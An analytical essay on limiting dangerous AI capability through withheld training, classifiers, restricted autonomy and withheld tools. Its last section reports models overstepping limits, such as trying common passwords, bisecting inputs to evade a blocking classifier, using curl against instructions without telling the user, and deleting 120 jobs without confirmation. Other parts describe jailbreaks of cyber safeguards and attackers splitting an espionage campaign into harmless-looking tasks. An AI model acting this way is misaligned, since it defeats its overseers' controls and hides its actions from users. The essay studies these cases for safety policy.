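The institute builds these networks with weaknesses that are common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who finds a reused password can log in without writing an exploit, so they don't need the skill that Anthropic had tried not to teach. Withholding that skill makes it harder to attack well-maintained software such as an up-to-date browser, but it may do very little to protect a small company that is years behind on its updates.

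The simulated networks are often easier to attack than real ones. They are small, the model starts with access to them, and nobody responds when it sets off an alarm. On CyScenarioBench, which includes active monitoring, Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of the challenges and Opus 5 solved only 33.7%. Opus 5 may therefore trail Mythos 5 by more when someone is defending the network.

### Blocking the skill at the point of use

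In Fable 5, Anthropic leaves the skill in the weights and tries to stop people from using it. A request passes through these stages:

1. A *probe*, a small program that reads the model's activations, checks all traffic for signs of harmful cyber work.
2. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it.
3. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request, subject to its own safeguards.

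Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. *Prohibited use* covers things like ransomware that help attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual use* includes writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it, which security professionals do every day. *Low-risk dual use* includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and *benign use* covers debugging, installing patches and investigating incidents. The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. They also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, because a request that looks low-risk might not be.

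Classifiers can suppress a skill much more completely than withholding training, at least when nobody is trying to evade them. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, on average after 27 of 300 allowed turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 ends up doing them. With its own safeguards on, Opus 4.8 made no progress on any Firefox target, and its success rate on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, fell from 78.8% to 1.0%.

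Determined attackers do better. Testers at the UK institute needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattack. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They hadn't finished testing when Anthropic released the model. In a public competition to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, around 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and none that worked for every task.

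Withholding training has its clearest advantage over classifiers when a model's weights are stolen. Someone who steals Fable 5's weights has Mythos 5 without the classifiers, while someone who steals Opus 5's has a model that still fails at nearly half of the Firefox exploits. Capability isolation could in principle combine the two approaches, but the published experiments used much smaller models.

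### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a bypass led to the model's suspension. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

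Anthropic then tried to reproduce the findings with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5. The bypass had apparently got users past the safety margin without giving them help that only Mythos 5 could provide. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but it made the right comparison, because a bypass matters only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

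The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, even though the blocked technique was available from several other models.

### False alarms and fallback models

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards as a whole, which also cover biology and some other topics, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Real attacks are presumably much rarer. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 involves an attack and the safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions. Even if they catch every attack, 499 of every 500 flagged sessions belong to people doing something legitimate.

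The safeguards also hinder work unrelated to security. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two sets of safeguards, and published their scores side by side. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because its cyber safeguards interfered with non-cyber tasks.

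Withholding training avoids this kind of error, since there is no filter that could wrongly block or allow a request. But a model that is bad at exploits is also less useful to legitimate users, such as a security team that wants to test its own systems, and nobody can restore the skill for that team by changing a setting.

For Opus 5, Anthropic combined a weaker model with lighter blocking. It expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but block the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which companies ship software, along with exploit writing and break-in testing. The reasoning is that defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't. This is less convincing for open-source software, whose code attackers can read as easily as anyone. Opus 5 also matched Mythos 5 at finding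 flaws in such software, so neither the classifiers nor not training the model for cyberattack keeps that skill from the public. Anthropic defends the choice by arguing that defenders gain more than attackers from learning what needs fixing.

The protection also depends on the weakness of the fallback model, which takes over when a request is blocked. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An attacker who gets past the safeguards this way receives only the weaker model's help. In July Anthropic began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, while Opus 5's own blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Using Opus 5 as the fallback for cyber requests too would raise the underlying success rate on Firefox from 8.8% to 52.4%, so a successful jailbreak would give an attacker much more help.

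### Who gets the full version

A company can remove a block for people it trusts, which gives blocking a large advantage over withholding. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for versions of the Opus models with fewer restrictions, and selected organisations can use Mythos. This is a sensible way to handle high-risk dual use, where the same request may come from a criminal or from a consultant the target has hired, and only the user's identity and authorisation distinguish them.

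But the company then depends on being able to check those things. The June suspension showed how hard that is at scale, since Anthropic couldn't establish even its users' nationality quickly enough to comply with the order. Vetting can also admit the wrong person, and an attacker can steal a legitimate user's account.

Access has nevertheless widened steadily. By November 9, when Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through programmes that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded. Newer models aren't always added to these programmes immediately, and an Anthropic support page lists Opus 5.5 as not yet available in the Cyber Verification Program.

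Both updates kept the arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards, but the blocking has become more selective. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If the safeguards hold up under attack, this is an improvement, because most of the blocked requests were probably harmless.

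Meanwhile, the underlying skill has kept growing. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities but less likely to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Fewer escapes help against a misaligned model, but not against a person who steals the weights and tells the model to attack something.

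### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic can limit only its own models, so the benefit depends on how far ahead of competitors' models they are. In spring 2026 the lead in exploit development was large: GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 points on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's 9.90. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. It explains that earlier comparisons had hidden the difference because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public therefore withheld a level of skill in exploit development that attackers couldn't get from GPT-5.5.

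Open-weight models are a more lasting problem than commercial rivals, because their developers can't suspend access to them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models lag 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. Counting from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between July 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough, because the lag in exploit development may differ from the lag in general ability.

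Persuading the developers of open-weight models to leave out cyber training would have limited benefit. A model can gain much of the skill through general progress, as Opus 5 did, and anyone with the weights can add the missing practice by fine-tuning. Exploits suit this kind of training because a program can check whether each attempt worked.

Anthropic presents its restrictions as a way to gain time. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Glasswing as a period in which defenders could fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

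Time is unusually valuable in this field because a patch permanently removes a flaw that an attacker might have used. But a patch protects only those who install it, and the UK institute's simulated networks include outdated software because so many organisations still run it. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws, although the same models can help find them before release.

Anthropic's rules allow for the expected loss of its lead. It grades a jailbreak's seriousness by how far the result takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For similar reasons, Anthropic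 favours letting Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that many other available models can find.

This makes sense for a single company, since blocking help that is freely available elsewhere burdens defenders and barely slows attackers. But if several companies adopt the same rule, a release with weak safeguards by any one of them makes a capability widely available and gives the others a reason to stop blocking it.

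## Limiting autonomy

Cyberattack skill kept returning to Anthropic's public models because it comes from ordinary programming ability. Autonomy ought to be easier to withhold, since much of it comes from the software that people build around a model. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. For it to pursue a goal over many steps, something else has to keep the goal in its input, add the result of each step and carry out the instructions it writes.

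### Four parts that a developer can withhold

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes one of several ways to divide autonomy into parts. In this scheme, even minimal agency requires a goal, perception and action, and a full agent also works in repeated cycles and adapts to feedback. The parts useful for limiting autonomy are those a developer can leave out separately.

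| Part | A system without it | How someone can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | answers one request and stops | a program repeats the goal at every step |
| Memory across sessions | starts each conversation from nothing | a program saves notes and puts them in the next prompt |
| Loop | never sees the results of its answers | a program feeds the results back and asks what to do next |
| Permission to act | waits for a person to approve each action | the person approves everything, or changes a setting |

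A simple version of the loop takes about a dozen lines of code and doesn't change the model's weights, so someone can restore a missing loop just by writing one. Restoring missing virology knowledge is harder because it requires finding the right papers and training the model on them.

But a loop only lets a model attempt long tasks. In 2023 hobbyists used a program called AutoGPT to run GPT-4 in a loop, and it mostly got stuck repeating itself because the model couldn't follow a long plan. If a model gets 95% of steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 78% of the time with the same loop.

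That reliability is in the weights, so a developer could in principle suppress it. Unfortunately, a model needs the same reliability to finish a long programming job or check a long proof.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the best-known case for building AI without one broad property. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the most acute risks come from AI that combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). He supports continuing to build powerful systems that do not combine all three, which he calls Tool AI.

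The 2026 Singapore Consensus adopted his diagram of three overlapping circles and gave examples. AlphaFold is highly intelligent about protein folding, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawn mower is only autonomous. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would be both autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive.

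These examples are convincing, but two of them have only one of the three properties, and the car lacks the property that is hardest to add. Connecting a car's driving network to different software would not enable it to write emails. Its makers would have to retrain it or build the car around a general model. AlphaFold is just as narrow, but a general agent can run it as a tool, and the combination may have all three properties.

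Intelligence is easier to add. Aguirre mentions a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but weak. If the assistant runs on a language model, its owner can switch to a stronger model when one comes out, without changing anything else.

Autonomy is probably the easiest property to add, and Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests "myopic" models with restricted planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would give up a lot of what people want from a capable system. In the same essay, he gave an 85% chance that known techniques, with no new research direction, would bring AI planning to human level and beyond.

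A highly capable general system that only answers questions sounds like the most attractive option, but it is also the easiest to turn into an autonomous agent.

The diagram also describes loss of control much better than it describes misuse. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system might need stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. An attacker who uses such a system supplies the autonomy, as the human director does in the three imaginary routes.

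### What Scientist AI would do

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build AI that is intelligent and general but has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would both help researchers understand the world and act as a guardrail on other people's agents. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. LawZero divides agency into affordances (what a system can do to the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. It plans to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

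The central component is a *Predictor*, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x), that the statement is true. If a doctor asks whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, the Predictor might return 0.7. It wouldn't order the drug, and it should have no goal that depends on whether its forecast comes true.

Developers train ordinary language models to predict what a person would write, then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio worries that the first stage teaches a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second teaches it to seek approval. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes.

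First, a program would label nearly all text in the data as a *communication act*, meaning that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time. It would label only things like direct measurements and proved theorems as facts. The Predictor would then learn to explain why people made their claims, and the truth of a claim is only one possible explanation.

Suppose a rumour has a 1% chance of being true. People would repeat it online with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. After seeing it online, a good Predictor would calculate:

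(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

The rumour is now about three times as likely to be true as before, but it is still almost certainly false. A user can use the second label to ask about the fact itself instead of what people would say about it.

The second change is *consequence invariance*. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A chatbot trained on users' reactions can learn to flatter them, but the Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so it gets no feedback about how its answers change the world.

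Any action takes place in separate code that people can inspect. Before releasing an answer, this code asks the Predictor how likely harm is if the system answers (p) and if it abstains (p₀). It withholds the answer when

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] − log[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] > α

where α is a threshold that the developer sets. If answering raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a system with α at 2 would stay silent.

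### How far the safety case goes

A Predictor with the goal of causing harm would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor, because these are rare among all possible Predictors and nothing in the training selects for them.

A toy calculation shows why coordination matters. Suppose a harmful scheme needs 20 answers to be wrong in the same direction, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being so by accident. The chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰ if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all follow from one shared misconception. The actual proof is more sophisticated, but it assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare, which experiments haven't yet tested at scale.

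Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They specify what the labelling program must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it doesn't stop anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

In 2026 LawZero made more progress on theory and funding than on working systems. In July it announced the safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and proposed experiments to test the assumptions. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It therefore isn't known whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as an ordinary model of similar cost.

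### Turning the Predictor into an agent

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast, the host Rob Wiblin put an obvious criticism to Bengio: it seems too easy to turn an oracle into an agent. Someone could do it like this:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Discard any that it considers too likely to cause harm.
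4. Carry out the best remaining action, record what happened and start again.

Leaving out the third step produces an agent with no guardrail. The Predictor doesn't need a goal of its own for this to work, because the goal is in the question.

Bengio accepts that there is demand for agents, and he now plans to follow the guardrail with an agentic Scientist AI that has similar safety guarantees. He warns that a clever agent paired with a separate guardrail may find proposals that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as attackers find jailbreaks. As a partial solution, he proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that it can reject questions when its confidence is low.

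The original Scientist AI plan withheld autonomy, while the agentic version would have plenty of autonomy and lack only hidden goals. Suppressing hidden goals may be the better way to prevent loss of control, because people can inspect a goal written into the code, but it doesn't stop someone from writing in a bad one.

### Why tools become agents

In the early 2010s, before today's language models, Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could work as a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a person to accept or ignore. A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and explains it, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep calculating an action separate from carrying it out, as they do in most software.

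The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, for two reasons. The first is economic. People want driving directions only so that they can arrive, and as AI gets faster, a person who checks its work becomes the bottleneck.

If an AI's part of a job takes nine hours and a person's checks take one, removing the person saves 10% of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, and the person's checks account for 92% of that. Removing the person then makes the job twelve times faster.

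The person's checks may also become less useful. Gwern describes chess contests in which people played with the help of programs. Human judgement helped at first, but from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

His second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at next. A medical trial that researchers can stop once the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients in a trial of fixed size. He adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent can learn when not to act.

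The economic argument has held up better. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is what a tool does, so a model can evidently learn a great deal without agency. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, to improve reasoning and programming. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this kind of training makes models more driven whether or not anyone wants an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

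A tool AI might recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan its owner can carry out with the available resources. The AI itself may be the most effective of those resources, so the best plan could well be to let it act, though the owner can still refuse. The tool could reach this conclusion by accurately estimating its own usefulness, even if it had no ambition.

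### OpenClaw

Users have since shown that they will quickly add autonomy when someone makes it easy. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, gives an ordinary language model all four of the missing parts. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It stores its memory in text files, checks for tasks at regular intervals, and can run commands and send messages. The user can choose the model, including an open-weight one.

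The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. That strongly supports Gwern's prediction about what people want. It is weaker evidence of danger, because most owners presumably ask for help with email and calendars, and a program that runs for months isn't necessarily pursuing a months-long plan.

More worryingly, the same document reports that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they work as agents than when they work as chatbots. A developer who tests only the chatbot could therefore miss risks that appear after a user adds the loop that turns the model into an agent. Developers also can't test every program that users will build around a model.

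### When people fill the gaps

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

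People chose the targets and built the software that ran the attack. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, including searching for weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting through stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The model made mistakes, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

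The attackers filled the role of the human director in the earlier table, which took little work. They supplied the goals and judged which organisation was worth attacking, so the model didn't have to do either. It didn't need unlimited permission either. Human approval at important steps is a standard safeguard, but here the attackers were the ones giving approval.

Less autonomy would still have made the campaign harder. If the model did 80% of the work, doing everything by hand would have taken people five times as much effort, or ten times as much if it did 90%. A government could probably hire the extra people, but a small criminal gang might not be able to. These figures depend on how one counts work, because choosing a target may matter more than a thousand automated scans. Even so, limiting autonomy probably reduces how many attacks people can carry out and how many groups can attempt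 them, without making any particular attack impossible.

### Who could hold the limit

Gwern argues that there is pressure to make AI more autonomous, but he accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow the change. People who favour limits can point to three ways of resisting this pressure.

A company that hosts its model can cap the number of steps, erase memory between sessions or require approval for certain actions. It can also look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and banned the accounts, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Detection is difficult because a loop on a user's computer sends the company a series of ordinary requests, and a legitimate programming agent produces much the same pattern. With an open-weight model, no company is in a position to monitor these requests.

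Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so developers would be responsible for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. In some cases executives would face criminal liability, and judges could order a halt to dangerous activities. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, which would give companies a financial reason to leave one property out.

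The exemption for passive systems is the weak point. Aguirre says elsewhere in the essay that regulators should assume people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model. By the same reasoning, regulators should assume people will add a loop to a capable general model, so an open-weight model of that kind shouldn't count as passive. A hosted model might count if the company could show that it detects and blocks such loops.

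Common standards would help with the competitive problem. A company that keeps people in the loop while its rivals don't will be slower and more expensive, but it loses much less if everyone follows the same rule. Aguirre points to aviation and medicine, where regulators hold whole industries to safety requirements that individual firms might be tempted to skip. Inspectors can find an aircraft or a drug factory fairly easily, but they would have much more trouble finding an agent on somebody's laptop. Standards therefore seem most promising for large companies and for uses such as banking or power supply, where an agent has to connect to already regulated systems.

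A temporary limit could also have a downside. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that if tools keep getting better at planning while agents lag behind, the first influential agents will have excellent planners available from the start. It considers the opposite policy of speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that people encounter dangerous agents while they are still weak. That policy would be risky because it gives up whatever protection the limit provides now. But the paper's concern fits the history of the loop, which was nearly useless in 2023 and became powerful as soon as people put better models in it.

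## Withholding tools

A loop lets a model take many steps, but what it can do at each step depends on its tools. The model only writes requests, which other software carries out, so whoever controls that software can refuse a request or never offer the tool.

Web access lets a model look up information and send it out. Code execution lets it run programs it has written. Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, give it access to accounts and databases. Some laboratories have equipment that a computer can operate. A payment method lets a model buy things it lacks.

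All of these are easier to withhold from an AI system than from a person. However, companies that build products on a hosted model usually run the tools on their own computers, so the model's developer has limited control over which tools they connect. With an open-weight model, the developer has no control. Withholding tools is therefore most useful to an organisation that runs an AI system on its own computers and worries that the system will misbehave or that an outsider will trick the system.

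### Least privilege, from airline clerks to agents

The main rules for withholding tools come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out principles for computers shared by many people. One is least privilege, which means giving programs and people only the access they need. For example, an airline's reservation clerk might be able to make and cancel bookings but not print the passenger list, so a police request for the list would have to go to a manager. Least privilege also limits the damage from honest mistakes.

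Another of their principles is to start from no access and list what is allowed, instead of starting from full access and listing what is forbidden. If an engineer forgets to list a permission, the program can't do part of its job and somebody soon complains, but a forgotten prohibition lets the program do something it shouldn't, and perhaps nobody notices. Yudkowsky similarly prefers to let an AI use only approved strategies.

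Checking a permission list can be hard because users may be able to change their own access. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. To answer, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the file's permissions, and whether he can change who can change them. An AI agent might likewise be able to edit its own settings, or pass a request to another agent with wider access.

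Agents also need permissions that change more often than a clerk's. An agent may book travel in the morning and edit a database in the afternoon, and if it keeps every permission it has needed, it will end up with far too many. Google's guidance on secure agents therefore calls for permissions that follow the current task and what the user currently wants. Anthropic made this cheaper with the release of Opus 5 by letting developers change a model's tools in the middle of a conversation without losing the stored processing of the earlier text.

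Developers usually combine permission lists with isolated environments, or sandboxes. OpenAI runs its GPT-5.3-Codex programming agent with network access off by default and lets it edit files only in its own workspace. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. An agent that can edit system files may be able to restore its own network access, and one with network access can send private files elsewhere.

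### Scores with and without tools

Giving a model the same test with and without a tool can help estimate what the tool contributes. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick search. For the version with tools, Anthropic lets the model search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam and marks an answer wrong if the model still found it on such a site.

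The table combines its results for three models with the Mythos Preview figures from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about the test, and the Mythos 5 figures that Anthropic published in June. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
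| Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

The gain is smallest for Mythos 5, which has the best score without tools, but this is weak evidence of a trend because Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, has a gain almost two points larger. The conditions also varied, since Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with tools, while Opus 5 was limited to 1 million.

Without search and code tools, Opus 5 scored 56.3% on this exam, while Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% with them. General progress between the two models made up for about 80% of what the tools had added to Opus 4.8's score. A developer who withheld the tools from Opus 5 would therefore still have had a model nearly as good at this exam as Opus 4.8 was with them.

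Tools matter much more on some other tests. Chartography consists of questions about specialised charts, such as contour maps and the candlestick charts traders use. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of an industrial part and writes code to rebuild it, and the score measures how closely the rebuilt shape overlaps the original. GDP.pdf uses long professional documents, and ArxivMath uses problems from recent mathematical research. On the first three, Anthropic provided a computer for running code and a tool for cropping images. Each cell gives the score without tools, then with them.

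| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 17.0 → 75.0 | 29.6 → 83.0 | 36.0 → 85.2 |
| BenchCAD | 27.7 → 52.1 | 36.6 → 82.1 | 37.8 → 67.8 |
| GDP.pdf | 77.5 → 84.8 | 83.4 → 85.5 | 81.8 → 87.3 |
| ArxivMath | – | 90.8 → 91.3 | – |

On Chartography the gain from tools falls from 58 points for Opus 4.8 to 49 for Mythos 5, as one would expect if better models need less help. On BenchCAD it nearly doubles from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Without tools Opus 5 was only somewhat better than its predecessor, but it was much better at using them to check and correct its own work. So a stronger model may need a tool less or get more out of it, and a developer can't assume which will happen. The gain on ArxivMath is tiny partly because there is little room to improve above 90%.

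### What a small gain can hide

These tests measure how much tools help a model answer questions or produce a piece of work, not what the tools would let it do in the world. A model that knew every answer on Humanity's Last Exam would score no higher with web access, but it could still use that access to send messages or copy files to another computer. A small gain on an exam is therefore no reason to think a tool is safe to provide.

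A gain from several tools together does not show which of them to withhold. Suppose a model scores 50 with no tools, 58 with search alone, 58 with code alone and 58 with both. Together the tools add 8 points, but removing either one leaves the score at 58 because the other provides the same gain. Developers can discover this only by removing tools separately and in combination, but most published comparisons are between all the tools and none.

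Withholding a tool is more promising when the tool greatly raises a model's score, at least for that model and that kind of work. A large gain shows that the model had no good substitute in the test. On Chartography, Opus 5 scored barely a third as much without code and cropping as it did with them.

### The missing image viewer

Opus 5 found a substitute for a withheld tool in one Frontier-Bench task. It had to write code that would rebuild a machine part as a 3D model from a drawing, but the task deliberately included no way to view the drawing. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wrote its own image-processing program, extracted the shapes from the raw pixels and reconstructed the whole part. It did this repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup succeeded in five attempts.

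This is possible because an image file is a grid of numbers. In a black-and-white drawing, a program can find where the brightness suddenly changes, join neighbouring dark pixels into lines and measure them. If the drawing has 10 pixels per millimetre, a line of 200 pixels represents an edge of 20 millimetres. A computer can do this quickly once somebody has written the program, but a person could hardly do it by reading the numbers.

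An image viewer is a *specific tool*, meaning it does one job. Code execution is a *general tool*, because the model can use it to build other tools, such as a calculator, a spreadsheet, a file converter or, in this case, a viewer. In the blocking-set model, the task required "viewer OR code execution", so withholding only the viewer did not block a model that could write one itself.

Anthropic chose this example for a product announcement, and a single task can't show how often such substitutions succeed. The example does show how a test of a restriction can become outdated. A developer who had tried the task only on the competing models would have concluded that withholding the viewer worked. Opus 5 didn't break any rule, because it had permission to run code and nobody had told it not to analyse the image.

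### What code can't replace

Code can transform information already in the computer, but it can't grow cells or purify a chemical. A program can simulate an experiment, which may be enough when scientists understand the process well. Otherwise, someone has to do the experiment. A model without a laboratory has to use someone else's, for example by paying a company or persuading a person to do the work. This requires a network connection, and usually money or an account.

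A credential, by contrast, is hard to replace because it is hard to forge. Saltzer and Schroeder describe one kind as an "unforgeable ticket", which proves that whoever presents it may use something. A well-made digital key is a long random number, so nobody can work it out by reasoning about the system. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take roughly 10 billion billion years.

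An agent can guess a weak credential. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities, which a program making a million guesses per second would exhaust in under half a second. Even a strong key doesn't help if someone has left a copy in a file the agent can read. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that attackers often can't defeat a protection by systematic guessing, so they look for a mistake in how it was built.

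Payment is also a general tool, although it works through other people. A model with enough money could rent computers, hire workers or order laboratory services. But payments are easier to limit than code. An organisation can cap the amount and restrict the agent to a short list of sellers, and the bank enforces both limits on a computer the agent can't reach.

### How often models try to get past a restriction

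Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of the model, along with some test sessions. It found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Attempts to get into a service illegitimately were even rarer. The overall rate was about the same as for Mythos 5. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal.

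A rate below 1 in 10,000 completions can still matter because a long task may involve hundreds of them. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including an attempt to get around a restriction, if attempts were spread evenly. They are probably concentrated in completions where the model runs into a restriction. If only 1 completion in 100 does, the same overall rate would mean an attempt in 1% of those cases. The count also excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

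The individual cases are more revealing than the rate:

- An early version lost access to a service when something accidentally logged it out. It tried common passwords, then found another way in that someone had left open.
- The same kind of early version ran into a classifier that had wrongly blocked its proposed code change. It ran the classifier itself, repeatedly dividing the input to find out what was triggering the block, so that it could avoid it.
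- A nearly finished version had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line programs. It reasoned that the rule would be absurd if taken literally, used a command-line program called curl and didn't tell the user.
- Another attempt to search the web from inside a sandbox failed, because the sandbox didn't have the flaw that the model was trying to exploit.

In the curl case, the model already had the means to fetch the page, and only a written instruction prohibited it. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Opus 5 similarly had a reminder to get fresh confirmation before deleting anything. It decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. The sandbox blocked the request regardless of the model's reasoning, whereas a written rule depends on how the model interprets it.

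The classifier case illustrates another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a protection shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works. A permission list satisfies this principle, because an agent that reads the list still can't do anything it leaves out. But an agent that can run a copy of a classifier can try inputs until one gets through, so developers should keep the classifier where the agent can't experiment on it.

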